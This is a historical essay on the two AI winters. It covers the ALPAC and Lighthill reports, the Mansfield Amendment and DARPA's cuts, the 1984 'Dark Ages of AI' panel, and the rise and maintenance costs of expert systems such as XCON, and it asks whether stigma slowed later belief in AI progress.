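# The two AI winters and how seriously later researchers and officials took AI progress

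## What the AI winters were and what they are said to have done

An AI winter is a period in which funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and confidence in it fall sharply after the field has failed to meet high expectations. Histories usually count two, the first from about 1974 to 1980 and the second from 1987 into the 1990s. The dates vary between histories, and at least one historian doubts that the first winter happened. Many people who tell the story also say that the downturns damaged AI's reputation so badly that scientists and governments were slow to believe later claims of major progress. Bender (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence* that "winter" is a metaphor used by the field's own proponents, in which research money is the sunlight.

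### The standard story

This history involves two approaches to building AI, symbolic AI and neural networks. In symbolic AI, which dominated from the 1960s to the 1980s, programs manipulate symbols by written rules. A well-known example is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for a 1971 thesis. It simulated a robot arm and a table of coloured blocks, and a user could type questions about the blocks or tell the arm to move them. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that learns the strengths of its connections from data. Most AI today uses neural networks, but for decades they were less favoured than symbolic AI. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, described both approaches to the readers of *Fortune* and judged programs that follow rules of thumb the more productive so far. In 1969 a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little the simple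 networks of the day could do, and funding for them dwindled.

Expert systems, symbolic programs that apply hundreds or thousands of rules from human specialists, were the main commercial AI product of the 1980s. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialists, wrote candidate rules, ran them on test cases and went back with questions when the program made a mistake. The showpiece was XCON, which turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into manufacturing configurations. The historian Thomas Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that XCON's first release had 480 rules, and that DEC boasted of saving more than $40 million a year with XCON and a related system.

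Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, gives the usual account of the cycle. Apparent breakthroughs lead researchers to predict rapid progress, governments and companies pour in money, progress stalls, and then the enthusiasm, the funding and the jobs dry up. The dates that most versions share are these:

- 1956: John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues organised a summer project at Dartmouth College. McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" for the grant proposal, which Bender describes as marketing from the start.
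- 1966: ALPAC, a scientific panel with backing from the US Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, published a damning report on machine translation. American money for translation research dried up.
- 1973: Britain's Science Research Council published the Lighthill report, a critical survey of AI by the applied mathematician James Lighthill. By the usual account, the British government then ended its support in all but two universities. Around the same time ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency and the largest funder of AI, became DARPA and began to demand clearer military uses for its money.
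- Early 1980s: companies took up expert systems. Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, in 1981, and DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983.
- From 1987: DARPA abandoned its self-driving land vehicle, and the market for expert systems collapsed over the following years.
- After 2012: money and attention returned with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Mitchell credits huge datasets from the Web, fast parallel chips and better training methods.

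Textbooks still repeat this outline. *Learning to Play* (2026), an introduction to reinforcement learning, covers both winters in a few lines. Histories disagree about the dates, however. Muehlhauser (2016), who compared histories of AI for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found some that begin the first winter near 1973 and a standard textbook that dates "a dose of reality" from 1966. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson remembered roughly 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes". *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) put earlier histories on a common scale, from +10 for high summer to -10 for deep winter, and concluded that AI has gone through many overlapping hype cycles, each belonging to a particular technique. The two winters may also be linked. According to *NLP Meets the World* (2025), the computer scientist James Hendler counted the fall in US government funding in the 1970s among the causes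 of the winter of the 1980s.

### What the pioneers had promised

The disappointment makes sense only in light of the forecasts made in the field's first years. Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the earliest AI programs with Allen Newell, predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover an important mathematical theorem and write music of aesthetic value. He went further in 1960, writing that "much less than 25 years" would bring the "technical capability of substituting machines for any and all human functions in organizations". Haigh quotes this passage in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM. In 1964, Burck found that Simon still stood by the 1957 forecast.

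Minsky, who founded the AI laboratory at MIT, was nearly as bold. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". But he had hedged in 1964, when he told *Fortune* that a computer able to hold a reasonable conversation might take ten years, or five with hard work, and that "if we loaf, we may never have it".

Muehlhauser checked the original sources and found that some of the best-known quotations are weaker than they look. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. In the same passage, he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in operating earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face service. So he was forecasting technical capability and did not expect machines to take every job.

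The most extreme quotation is the least reliable. Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky in *Life* magazine as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "from three to eight years", but Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and imagined the Stanford robot Shakey roaming the moon for months when, by one historian's account, it could barely manage a straight corridor. The article is therefore weak evidence of what researchers believed. The signed statements of 1960 and 1967 are enough to show what sponsors had reason to expect, and Simon's deadline passed in 1985 with his prediction far from being met.

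### The 1984 panel

The term "AI winter" appeared in print during the boom, before the collapse it now refers to. *Machinery of the Mind*, a book that describes the 1984 annual convention of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Austin, Texas, quotes a software company's brochure that declared "Artificial intelligence has finally come of age" and calls the line a common refrain there. At the same convention Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, introduced a panel with a gloomier title, *The Dark Ages of AI*, and *AI Magazine* printed the transcript a year later (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985).

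McDermott asked the audience to imagine the worst case five years later. The Strategic Computing Initiative collapses because its autonomous vehicles "fail to roll". The Fifth Generation comes to nothing, and the Japanese government gets out of computing. Every start-up fails, and Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and the other large companies lose interest. After a big backlash, nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurry to rename their projects.

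McDermott said that some people were already calling this condition the "AI Winter". The phrase alluded to nuclear winter, the hypothesis that soot from a nuclear war would block sunlight and cool the planet, which scientists had brought to wide attention the year before. McDermott joked about the parallel, saying someone had asked him whether a nuclear winter was what happened when funding for nuclear weapons stopped.

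Right after describing the scenario, McDermott said he did not think it very likely, "nor even a milder version of it". To prevent it, he wanted the field to discipline itself and educate the public. Later writers have nonetheless treated the speech as a prophecy. Mitchell quotes it as a warning and adds that a new winter set in about five years later.

The panel's transcript does not contain the chain reaction described in a popular retelling, in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press and then to funders. Roger Schank, also of Yale, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He feared big business, because large companies were setting up AI groups whose members knew little about AI. He expected that when those groups disappointed, company presidents would complain at the level of the Secretary of Defense, over the heads of the officials who understood the research.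 Minsky, whom some accounts credit with the warning, was not on the panel.

The other speakers were calmer. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shake-out among expert-system companies but thought government funding would continue and probably grow. A questioner reminded him that DARPA had cut back speech-understanding research in the late 1970s after a five-year project that people saw as a failure. Ohlander replied that the bulk of the AI programme had stayed intact and that the chances of a repeat were "nil". B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University foresaw an "AI dusk", with a smaller and less fragile bubble.

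John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, the designer of XCON, challenged the premise that disappointed customers would abandon AI. He considered four mistaken expectations: that AI systems could do almost anything, that a day's training was enough to build one, that every project would succeed, and that a finished system would never err. In each case, he saw no reason for them to do so and thought they would simply become better informed. An audience member objected that companies relying on a book and a tutorial did have high hopes, and that the panel should not dismiss the danger.

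Another speaker from the floor worked in a four-person AI group at one of America's fifty largest companies. The speaker said the group was already managing expectations: "We're trying to drop the term 'AI.'" This was at the height of the boom, when AI was still attracting large amounts of money.

### From downturn to disbelief

The claim that the AI winters had lasting effects has three parts: that the downturns happened, that they left a stigma, and that the stigma led researchers and officials to discount later progress. Stigma here means a loss of standing that attaches to a subject or its name regardless of the quality of the particular work. One part can be true even if the next is false, and each requires different evidence.

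Budgets, contracts, cancelled programmes and company accounts can show whether funding fell. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, proposes wider measures of the field's health, such as course enrolments, the number of researchers, conference attendance and publications. The two kinds of record can show opposite trends because early funding was so concentrated. By some reports, ARPA spent more on AI than all other funders worldwide combined, and most of that money went to MIT and Stanford. A cut could badly hurt their laboratories while the field grew elsewhere. It would also be remembered prominently, since people from those laboratories were the most likely to give keynotes and write memoirs.

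A stigma is harder to establish. The best evidence would be the same work faring worse when it was called "AI" than when it was called something else. Personal testimony comes close. Mitchell, who finished a doctorate in 1990, was advised not to use the term "artificial intelligence" on job applications. Renaming alone is weaker evidence. The company group in Austin was dropping the label before any collapse, and the machine-learning researchers of the 1990s drew on statistics, so their methods were different enough to justify a new name.

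Drew McDermott wrote in 1976, in a passage quoted by Muehlhauser, that AI had "always been on the border of respectability". To the extent he was right, the winters cannot have caused all of the field's poor standing. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that no AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010. Prejudice against the field could explain that gap, but so could the award committees' honest view that other areas had achieved more.

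The useful evidence for the last step, from stigma to disbelief, is what people wrote or forecast while AI was improving and the reasons they gave. If the winters caused the disbelief, doubters should cite them, or people who lived through them should be more sceptical than newcomers with the same technical knowledge. Muehlhauser reports something close to this within the field. After about 1973, few experts seemed to discuss human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because many had learned from the failure of the earlier optimism. This is an effect of disappointment on belief, but it differs from stigma because people who have learned to be cautious should change their minds when results improve, while people influenced by stigma would refuse to look at the results.

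The word "winter" also blurs two different events: a funding bust, when money and investment fall, and a capability stall, when AI systems stop improving much. The second winter was clearly a funding bust, but Communications of the ACM reports that DARPA's speech recognition work progressed well during Strategic Computing, while other parts of the program disappointed. It also reports that the research behind deep learning continued under names such as "pattern recognition". According to Bender, work on practical tasks normally continues when AI is out of fashion, often without the label. *Learning to Play* likewise describes progress continuing through the first funding bust.

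Investment in AI can also grow faster than its capabilities. Muehlhauser quotes a 1984 *Fortune* article in which Minsky and Schank argued that the expert systems then attracting so much money relied largely on twenty-year-old programming techniques, which cheaper computers had made practical.

*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) argues that the leading methods of those periods faced limits that mathematics can identify, in addition to overpromising and weak hardware. The paper presents these limits as a necessary condition for the winters but does not claim that they were sufficient. A method can stall without determining what happens to the field or its funding.

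The same distinction applies to talk of a third winter. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026), which models investment in AI as a series of booms and busts, lists disillusionment, regulatory shocks and technological stagnation as possible triggers for a collapse in demand, but only stagnation is a stall in capability. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it*, cites a Bank of America survey from November 2026 in which a record net 38 percent of fund managers said companies were overinvesting in AI, and 52 percent thought at least one of the biggest builders of AI infrastructure would announce lower spending within six months. Those answers are about returns on spending, and a fund manager could give them while expecting the technology to keep improving.

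## Government reports and archives on the cuts of the 1970s

### ALPAC and machine translation

In the standard story, the earliest cut was to machine translation, several years before the first winter is usually said to begin. The three agencies behind the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) had supported machine translation research for about a decade (Hutchins 1996). The National Academy of Sciences set up the panel in April 1964 at the request of the director of one of the agencies, the National Science Foundation (NSF). John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, chaired it. Opinions differ on his fitness for the job. The Scientist's *Machine Translation Resurrected* describes him as "a non-linguist", while the British AI pioneer Donald Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, credited him with "far-reaching knowledge of the technical area".

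In *Language and Machines* (1966), ALPAC started from what the government needed. Before the chapter on the state of machine translation, the report has chapters on how many translators the government employed, what it spent on translation, how long scientists take to learn Russian, and whether there was a shortage of translators or even "a possible excess of translation". ALPAC found no shortage that machines were needed to fill.

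The report then compared machine translation with human translation for quality, speed and cost. Hutchins singles out John Carroll's evaluation, printed as an appendix, which had as much impact as the 34-page report itself. Carroll had readers score sentences translated from Russian for intelligibility and for how much of the original meaning they kept, and the human translations did clearly better. A human editor could correct the machine's output, but this used up most of what machine translation saved.

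By ALPAC's count, government agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation. The committee saw no early prospect of useful machine translation, but it recommended that the government support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science in its own right, and pay separately for practical aids to human translators.

Accounts of how machine translation lost its funding conflict. According to The Scientist, funding was "abruptly cut off", although some support continued, and the NSF gave the field no further attention until it co-sponsored a conference in 1985. But Nelson (1967), reporting in *Science* soon after ALPAC finished its work, wrote that the sponsoring agencies had been growing more pessimistic and reducing their funds for four or five years. Nelson was writing at the time, and the earlier decline helps explain why the agencies commissioned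 ALPAC, since they had reason to want an outside opinion on a programme they already doubted. ALPAC probably hastened the end of a programme that was already shrinking.

### Lighthill's commission

British officials sought their own outside opinion five years later, in September 1971, when Brian Flowers, the chairman of the Science Research Council, wrote to James Lighthill, the Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge. Lighthill was an authority on fluid flow and had run the Royal Aircraft Establishment, but he had never worked in AI. The council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and Edinburgh, which had one of the two main British AI groups, wanted to buy a PDP-10, the American computer that most US AI laboratories used.

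Lighthill finished his survey in July 1972. He described it as the view of a lay person after two months of reading, conversation and letters. In *What is science for?*, the historian Jon Agar (2020) reports an estimate of its cost from the archives, £491.40 for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day.

The council published the survey in 1973 with replies from four other scientists. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains no costed recommendations from Lighthill and no instruction to close a laboratory. He removed all his comments on particular British projects before publication, and he expected the council's boards and committees to make the detailed decisions.

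### The case against category B

Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term purpose. Category A was advanced automation, in which machines replace people at specific tasks such as reading printed characters, recognising speech or proving theorems. Category C was the use of computers to study the central nervous system, for example by modelling the cerebellar cortex or testing theories of visual memory. Both had clear aims. Category A was more closely related to control engineering and general computer science than to other AI research, and Category C was more closely related to biology and psychology.

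Category B lay between the other two, and the letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill used "robot" to mean any device that mimics a range of human functions without trying to replace people in useful work, so he included chess programs and SHRDLU, a program that conversed about a table of blocks. He thought AI was a coherent field only if this work connected automation with brain research. If it did not, the council could fund automation as engineering and brain research as biology, without a policy for AI.

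Lighthill judged that the work he called the bridge, which included robotics and general problem-solving, had failed. Robots with cameras and arms needed large amounts of computer time to tell apart everyday objects of very different shapes, and even the coordination an octopus can learn had proved very hard to engineer. Programs that solved puzzles in simplified worlds did better, but only when programmers had built in extensive human knowledge of the particular problem. He found that general problem-solving programs had always disappointed on real problems. After twenty-five years of effort, the best chess programs played like English county club players, and he credited mostly the people who had designed the formula for scoring positions.

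Lighthill, a mathematician, identified one general cause, the "combinatorial explosion". If a program must choose among 10 possible moves at every step, the number of possible paths multiplies by 10 each time, so ten steps give 10 billion paths and twenty give 100 billion billion. A computer that checks a million paths a second would need less than three hours for ten steps, but about three million years for twenty. Making the computer a thousand times faster would add only three steps in the same time. Lighthill believed this was why methods that worked for a few blocks or ten spoken digits did not extend to anything larger, and why faster machines had not overcome the difficulties of automatic theorem proving.

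The usual remedy is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that lets the program discard most paths without examining them. If a heuristic leaves only two moves to consider at each step, the twenty-step problem shrinks to about a million paths, which the computer can examine in one second. Lighthill agreed that heuristics were the only methods found effective. But they came from human experience, so he thought the programmer supplied the intelligence and the computer contributed speed and reliability.

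Some researchers had told James Lighthill that SHRDLU, the program described in Terry Winograd's thesis, had revived their optimism. In a postscript, Lighthill praised the thesis warmly but concluded that a large computer with very sophisticated programming had been only just enough for slow conversation about a table-top. Extending the method to a wider subject, he argued, would meet the combinatorial explosion again.

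He was also hard on automation, although he supported it. He called the money spent on machine recognition of ordinary speech "wholly wasted", and cited ALPAC's review as proof that machine translation had cost enormous sums and produced very little. He compared this work with conventional engineering, such as a British automatic landing system for aircraft built with classical control methods. Regulators had accepted that the system would fail less than once in ten million landings.

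### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a professor of experimental psychology at Sussex, wrote the longest defence. He proposed that B should stand for "basic" research, aimed at discovering what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour and stating the principles behind them, whether or not animals use them or they have any industrial application. By his account, most of the useful ideas had spread from this work, including the list-processing languages that researchers elsewhere had adopted. He considered robots valuable because they took their input directly from the world, and said that nobody had appreciated how messy real images are until someone connected a camera to a computer.

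Sutherland was unimpressed by Lighthill's argument about the combinatorial explosion. He said AI researchers had known about the problem for years and were studying how to find good heuristics for it. He also thought the failure of the wilder forecasts was irrelevant to the merit of the field's achievements. Lighthill had speculated that men might build robots to compensate for being unable to give birth, and Sutherland pointed out that a scientist's unconscious motives have no bearing on the value of the science.

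Yet Sutherland wrote that Britain had little first-class basic AI, that much of its work was about seven years behind that of the three main American laboratories, and that spending a large sum such as £1 million at once would not be profitable. He wanted the council to send young researchers to the United States, buy a PDP-10, and fund any promising individuals generously for five to seven years.

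Roger Needham, of the Cambridge Computer Laboratory, basically agreed with Lighthill. He denied that AI deserved credit for its supposed by-products, several of which he had seen years earlier in library automation and other fields. He called "Artificial Intelligence" "a rather pernicious label" for a mixed group of activities and thought people should forget it as soon as possible. But he warned the council against a blanket decision either way, because refusing support to everything called AI would penalise sound attempts to make computers do new things, while giving it privileged access to money would waste resources.

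Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who led a theoretical psychology unit at Edinburgh, accepted Lighthill's criticism of AI as technology but disagreed about the science. He thought Lighthill attached too much importance to the brain's hardware and too little to its software. A theory of language or vision written as a program has to be precise, and running it exposes its defects. He suggested "cognitive science" as a name for the disciplines that would benefit, and had some sympathy for Sutherland's redefinition of category B.

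Donald Michie, the founder of Edinburgh's AI research, attacked Lighthill's procedure as well as his conclusions. Lighthill had listed some fifty people whose work or comments had helped him. According to Michie's reply, Lighthill had only read the papers of the leading Americans on the list and had not asked for their opinions. Michie also compared a laboratory robot to a wind tunnel. He argued that aerodynamics, not the building of wind tunnels, links aircraft engineering to the study of bird flight, and that AI was trying to develop the equivalent theory for intelligence.

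Of the four, only Michie defended the quality of British research, and the research he defended was largely his own. Sutherland and Needham both admitted that they were not experts in AI, so their judgements carry less weight, but neither was hostile to computing. The published record therefore does not support the claim that one outsider overruled a united profession.

John McCarthy, who had named the field, gave the American reply in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, printed in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1974. He objected that Lighthill's three categories left out AI's main scientific activity, the study of how to represent information and solve problems independently of any application or any brain. He too noted that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He replied that the aircraft landing system worked because radio signals gave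 the plane's exact position and someone had guaranteed a clear, straight runway. Landing on an unprepared dirt strip that might have cows on it, he argued, would require AI.

McCarthy then asked whether the field had deserved the attack, and conceded several faults. He said too many papers reported that a computer had done something new but did not explain how. Inventors of general schemes for intelligence had published predictions, with dates, that proved mistaken, and he wished they would express their hopes more guardedly. He judged AI "only moderately successful" so far, with progress steadier than in most social sciences but less steady than in many physical sciences. He also mentioned that he stood to lose £250 if chess programs had not improved beyond the amateur level by 1978.

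### The quarrel at Edinburgh

Michie had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes how Edinburgh became a key hub for AI in the 1960s under Michie's direction, attracting Longuet-Higgins among others. The University of Edinburgh dates his Experimental Programming Unit to January 1965 and the larger Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception to October 1966. The psychologist Richard Gregory also joined but left for Bristol in 1970.

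The laboratory faced hostility within its own university. James Fleck, whose 1982 study of British AI is the main scholarly account of these years, attributed this to "the surfeit of publicity" and above all to the fact that the laboratory did more research than teaching, which annoyed departments with heavy teaching loads. Lighthill had access to such views. Agar found that Lighthill wrote to Michie in February 1972 and, two days later, to Cook, a scientist about to leave Edinburgh for Cambridge. Agar suspects that Cook's briefing was particularly frank.

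Agar concludes that the council also influenced the inquiry by giving Lighthill a "preliminary steer", which made the report less independent than it appeared. After receiving the report, Flowers, the council's chairman, planned a group to consider it. He would chair the group himself, and the members he picked included Lighthill and two of the report's published commentators, Needham and Sutherland.

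Agar's main explanation is Lighthill's philosophy of research. Throughout his career, Lighthill held that the best science is closely tied to practical problems. He once delayed a paper on aerodynamic noise for sixteen months to rewrite it in terms that aircraft engine designers could understand. He also thought that a good school of applied mathematics needed some members in close contact with the people who used its results. Someone with these convictions would naturally approve of factory automation and be suspicious of a robot that stacked toy blocks.

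Two details complicate this explanation. Fleck described Michie's projects as having goals with possible industrial uses, and noted that Michie had helped launch a company to sell software developed in the department. Agar wonders whether Lighthill knew of this and disregarded it. Agar also found that Michie had drawn the field as a dumbbell in a mid-1960s survey for the council, with advanced automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a question mark on the bar connecting them. Lighthill's map of the field resembles this drawing so closely that Agar believes he must have taken it, directly or indirectly, from Michie, whose laboratory it damaged.

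Michie also complained that the chairman had commissioned Lighthill's report privately and that the governing council never formally considered it, although people within the organisation discussed it. By contrast, the council had commissioned and endorsed a review of computing research by its own Computing Science Committee, which it published in June 1972. That review named machine intelligence as one of three long-range topics that deserved more support. Michie compared Lighthill's report to a solitary locomotive coming down a single track from the opposite direction, "flying the Chairman's colours".

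The dates support part of this complaint. Michie dates the cancellation of FREDDY, the Edinburgh robot project, to February 1973 and the publication of the report to April. Public reaction to the report therefore cannot have caused the cancellation. If Lighthill's criticism did, it was through the private version that had been circulating among officials. The cancellation was also odd by Lighthill's own standards. FREDDY was a system for computer-controlled assembly, and Lighthill had named the automation of factory assembly as possibly one of the most promising areas in category A, citing a £40 million Japanese programme.

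Michie's recollections may not be fully reliable. In 1973 he implied that Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see the robot, but in 1990 he wrote that Lighthill had asked to see it and had not wanted anyone to operate or explain it.

Michie relied on Fleck's study and his own experience for his account of what closed and who left. He described a "wholesale shut-down" and a "mass exodus" of trained researchers, who had to go abroad when funding collapsed. The most gifted left first, he wrote, because they could most easily find jobs. Lighthill seems to have expected the researchers to join ordinary automation or neuropsychology groups in Britain, but most went overseas. Michie gave no total for the money withdrawn or the number of people who left.

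The university's reorganisation suggests that AI at Edinburgh was not completely shut down. Williams (2024) records that Edinburgh created a Department of Artificial Intelligence under Bernard Meltzer in 1974 and put Michie in a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit. Longuet-Higgins left that year. In a 1982 letter that Agar found, Lighthill claimed that his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" by allowing the main work to go on while "Michie moved to the sidelines". Both men were defending themselves, but their accounts can be reconciled, since Michie's robotics lost its money and staff while a department with AI in its name survived elsewhere in the university.

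The overview printed with the online edition of the Lighthill symposium names Edinburgh and Sussex as Britain's two main AI groups before the report. Britain is often said to have stopped supporting AI in all but two universities. Because the field already had two main groups, this would have been a much smaller change than it sounds, although smaller groups and new applicants could still have suffered badly. The overview also describes a "massive loss of confidence" among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade.

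### The Mansfield Amendment and DARPA

In the United States the pressure came from Congress. The Mansfield Amendment, named after the Senate majority leader Mike Mansfield, barred the Defense Department from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". It was section 203 of the military procurement authorisation act for the 1970 fiscal year, which became law in November 1969. A year later Congress relaxed the wording to allow research that, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense, had a potential military relationship. Some histories misdate the amendment to 1973, possibly because AI laboratories were feeling the change around then.

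The Mansfield Amendment covered all research funded by the Defense Department, but AI was unusually exposed to it because ARPA had let its few favoured laboratories choose their own problems since the early 1960s. That freedom shrank after the agency became DARPA in 1972. George Heilmeier, who took over as director in 1975, was known for requiring every proposal to explain what it would achieve, who would care, what it would cost and how anyone could check its progress.

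DARPA's speech-understanding programme shows how such a policy could end a project that had met its targets. From 1971 to 1976, the agency spent about $15 million on systems meant to understand connected speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary and misinterpret fewer than 10 percent of sentences. Harpy, built at Carnegie Mellon University, reached the goal in 1976 with a 1,011-word vocabulary and an error rate of about 5 percent. It did so by storing the permitted sentences as a network of sounds and searching for the path that best matched the spoken input.

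The network was also Harpy's weakness, because speakers had to keep to sentence patterns that the designers had allowed for. The computers of the day also processed speech far more slowly than people talk. The result beat the written specification but did not let military users speak freely to a machine, so it could reasonably be called either a success or a failure. DARPA did not fund the follow-on programme that the researchers had hoped for. The original programme ran for its planned five years, although later talk of a cancelled $3 million grant can make it sound as if the contract was broken off in disgust.

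### Failed promises or a change of policy

Lighthill cannot have started the American cuts. Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment almost two years before Flowers first wrote to him, and ALPAC had reported three years before that. The influence the documents record ran from the United States to Britain, since Lighthill used ALPAC as evidence. American researchers knew of his report. Agar cites a letter to Flowers in May 1973 from Nils Nilsson and ten others at Stanford, MIT and elsewhere, and another in June from Charles Rosen of the Stanford Research Institute. Someone at DARPA may have used the report to support decisions the agency was already inclined to make, but the researchers' letters are not evidence of that.

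The difference in scale also makes a large effect unlikely. In 1973 Michie estimated that the American effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one. In 1990 he still blamed Lighthill for the damage in Britain, but allowed that underfunding the field there might not have harmed it in America or Japan. He was answering Martin Lam, who had argued that AI research was too widespread for Lighthill's pessimism to have been self-fulfilling.

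Broken promises were certainly part of the argument, but whether they caused the cuts is harder to settle. Lighthill reported that respected scientists had written to him in 1972 predicting a possible all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines more intelligent than people by 2000. He said such letters justified comparing earlier predictions with results. McCarthy, who opposed Lighthill, admitted that colleagues had made predictions with specific dates that failed.

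But sponsors were also changing what they asked of science in general. The Mansfield Amendment applied to physicists and oceanographers as much as to AI researchers. In Britain, Lord Rothschild's report of November 1971 recommended that government departments act as customers, commissioning applied research for a stated purpose. Lighthill, who shared the sponsors' belief that research should have practical ties, wrote his survey during the controversy over that report. He remarked that the public regarded scientists' ability to make wise decisions on research policy as "being on trial".

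These explanations work together. A sponsor who pays able people to follow their curiosity has little reason to mind if a chess program stays at club level, but one who wants a usable product will notice at once. Early AI researchers had forecast products and abilities, so the field was easy to fault under the new terms. Comparing AI with other basic research that had the same sponsors but had promised less would be the clearest way to separate the two causes. If those fields lost as much funding, the promises mattered little. None of the official reports or replies includes this comparison.

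The British papers show that stigma existed before the cuts. In August 1972 Sutherland complained of an "alleged stigma attached to work on robotics", and Needham was ready to drop the name "artificial intelligence". Lighthill forecast that continued failure in category B would bring a "progressive loss of prestige" and then reduced funding. Michie believed that the report turned this poor standing into official doctrine, and that fear of it still determined the name of Britain's Alvey computing programme in the 1980s.

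## Programme and company records on the collapse of the late 1980s

Customers could check the promises of the 1980s more easily than those of the 1960s, because AI now had products with prices and running costs. Companies bought expert systems and special computers to run them, and DARPA paid for machines that would see, hear and plan. The companies and DARPA both began to pull back in 1987, for partly different reasons.

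### How an expert system runs

An expert system combines a store of rules with an inference engine, the program that applies them. A working memory holds the facts of the current case. The engine finds rules whose conditions all match those facts, picks one and carries out its action, which changes the working memory. It repeats this cycle until no rule applies.

XCON, DEC's program for configuring computers, worked this way. Three much simplified rules give the idea:

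- If the order includes a disk drive but no controller to run it, add a controller.
- If a controller has no place yet and a cabinet has a free slot, put the controller there.
- If a controller has no place yet and no cabinet has a free slot, add a cabinet.

If a customer orders a disk drive and a cabinet that is already full, the engine adds a controller, finds no slot for it, adds a second cabinet and puts the controller in it. This sequence follows from the rules and the customer's order, and no programmer wrote it down.

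XCON's real rules were longer. John McDermott called the program R1, and in his 1980 paper *R1* he translated a rule with eight conditions, including the number of slots a part needed and the position of the hardware that held them. When several rules matched, the engine applied the most specific one, on the assumption that someone had written it for just that situation.

The task also suited the method unusually well. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible moves at each, so the number of possible sequences had more than 470 digits. Lighthill thought this kind of combinatorial explosion would defeat AI. XCON avoided it because its rules nearly always contained enough knowledge to choose a move that it would not have to undo. It sometimes had to try several possibilities, but only when arranging certain modules. Doctors rarely have enough knowledge to choose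 this way, because they often have to act before the facts are in.

### XCON and the cost of upkeep

DEC let customers choose their own components, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind, with about 90 parts each. Its engineers had tried and failed several times to automate order checking with conventional software. McDermott recalled in *The Formative Years* that he built a prototype of about 250 rules with three months' work, and that it could handle simple orders. He guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed, but it had about a third, because special cases took twice as many rules as the basic task.

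In late 1979 six DEC experts spent two months checking the program's work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easily fixed. By June 1980 the program had 772 rules. The usual figure of 480 includes only the rules for configuration itself.

McDermott also thought he had been lucky. He and DEC had nearly begun with the PDP-11, an older line of computers with more than ten times as many components and vaguer constraints on how they fitted together. He believed that DEC would probably never have adopted the program if they had. The example that salesmen cited throughout the boom was therefore a favourable case, as McDermott had said in print by 1981.

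Soloway and colleagues (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC was rewriting it in a new language designed to make maintenance easier. Wright (1993) called upkeep the system's most serious drawback and cited DEC's estimate that 40 to 50 percent of its product knowledge changed each year.

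Part of the difficulty comes from the way the engine works. Each rule responds to whatever the others have left in working memory rather than being called by them directly, and a new rule takes precedence over an old one if it is more specific. Anyone can see the consequences of adding a fourth rule to a set of three, but a maintainer adding one to a set of 6,200 has to know a great deal about both the products and the program.

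DEC still saved much more from its expert systems than it spent maintaining them. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* puts the savings from XCON at $25 million a year, below the $40 million that DEC claimed for XCON and a related system. It also says XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems by 1989. If each cost $100,000 a year, maintenance would have cost about $6 million a year, well below either estimate of the savings.

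Few companies besides DEC could save enough with an expert system to cover its upkeep. The savings depend on how often people use the system, while the upkeep depends on how often the knowledge in it changes. A manufacturer with a hundredth of DEC's orders might save a hundredth as much and still have to revise its rules just as often. Companies that had bought software to replace scarce experts also found that they had to hire a new kind of expert to maintain it, at wages the boom had pushed up.

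Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, adds several other complaints about expert systems. They were brittle, giving unreliable answers at the edge of their knowledge, and they could not learn. They also often automated only a small part of a job. A program that diagnosed illness, for example, did little for doctors, who spend most of their time on other things.

### Shells and Lisp machines

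According to Senator, estimates of investment in the field are typically around $1 billion for 1985 alone. Much of the excitement concerned "shells", expert systems with the rules taken out. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford had made the first well-known shell by removing the medical knowledge from MYCIN, a program that diagnosed blood infections. A customer could in principle buy a shell, fill it with rules about insurance or engines, and start work. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) mentions M.1, a $12,000 shell for the IBM personal computer.

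Expert-system shells sold badly because customers still had to get knowledge out of specialists and into rules, which was most of the cost of an expert system. Buyers therefore wanted programs that already contained the knowledge their business needed. Companies that had hoped to support themselves by selling general software went back to consulting and building systems one at a time.

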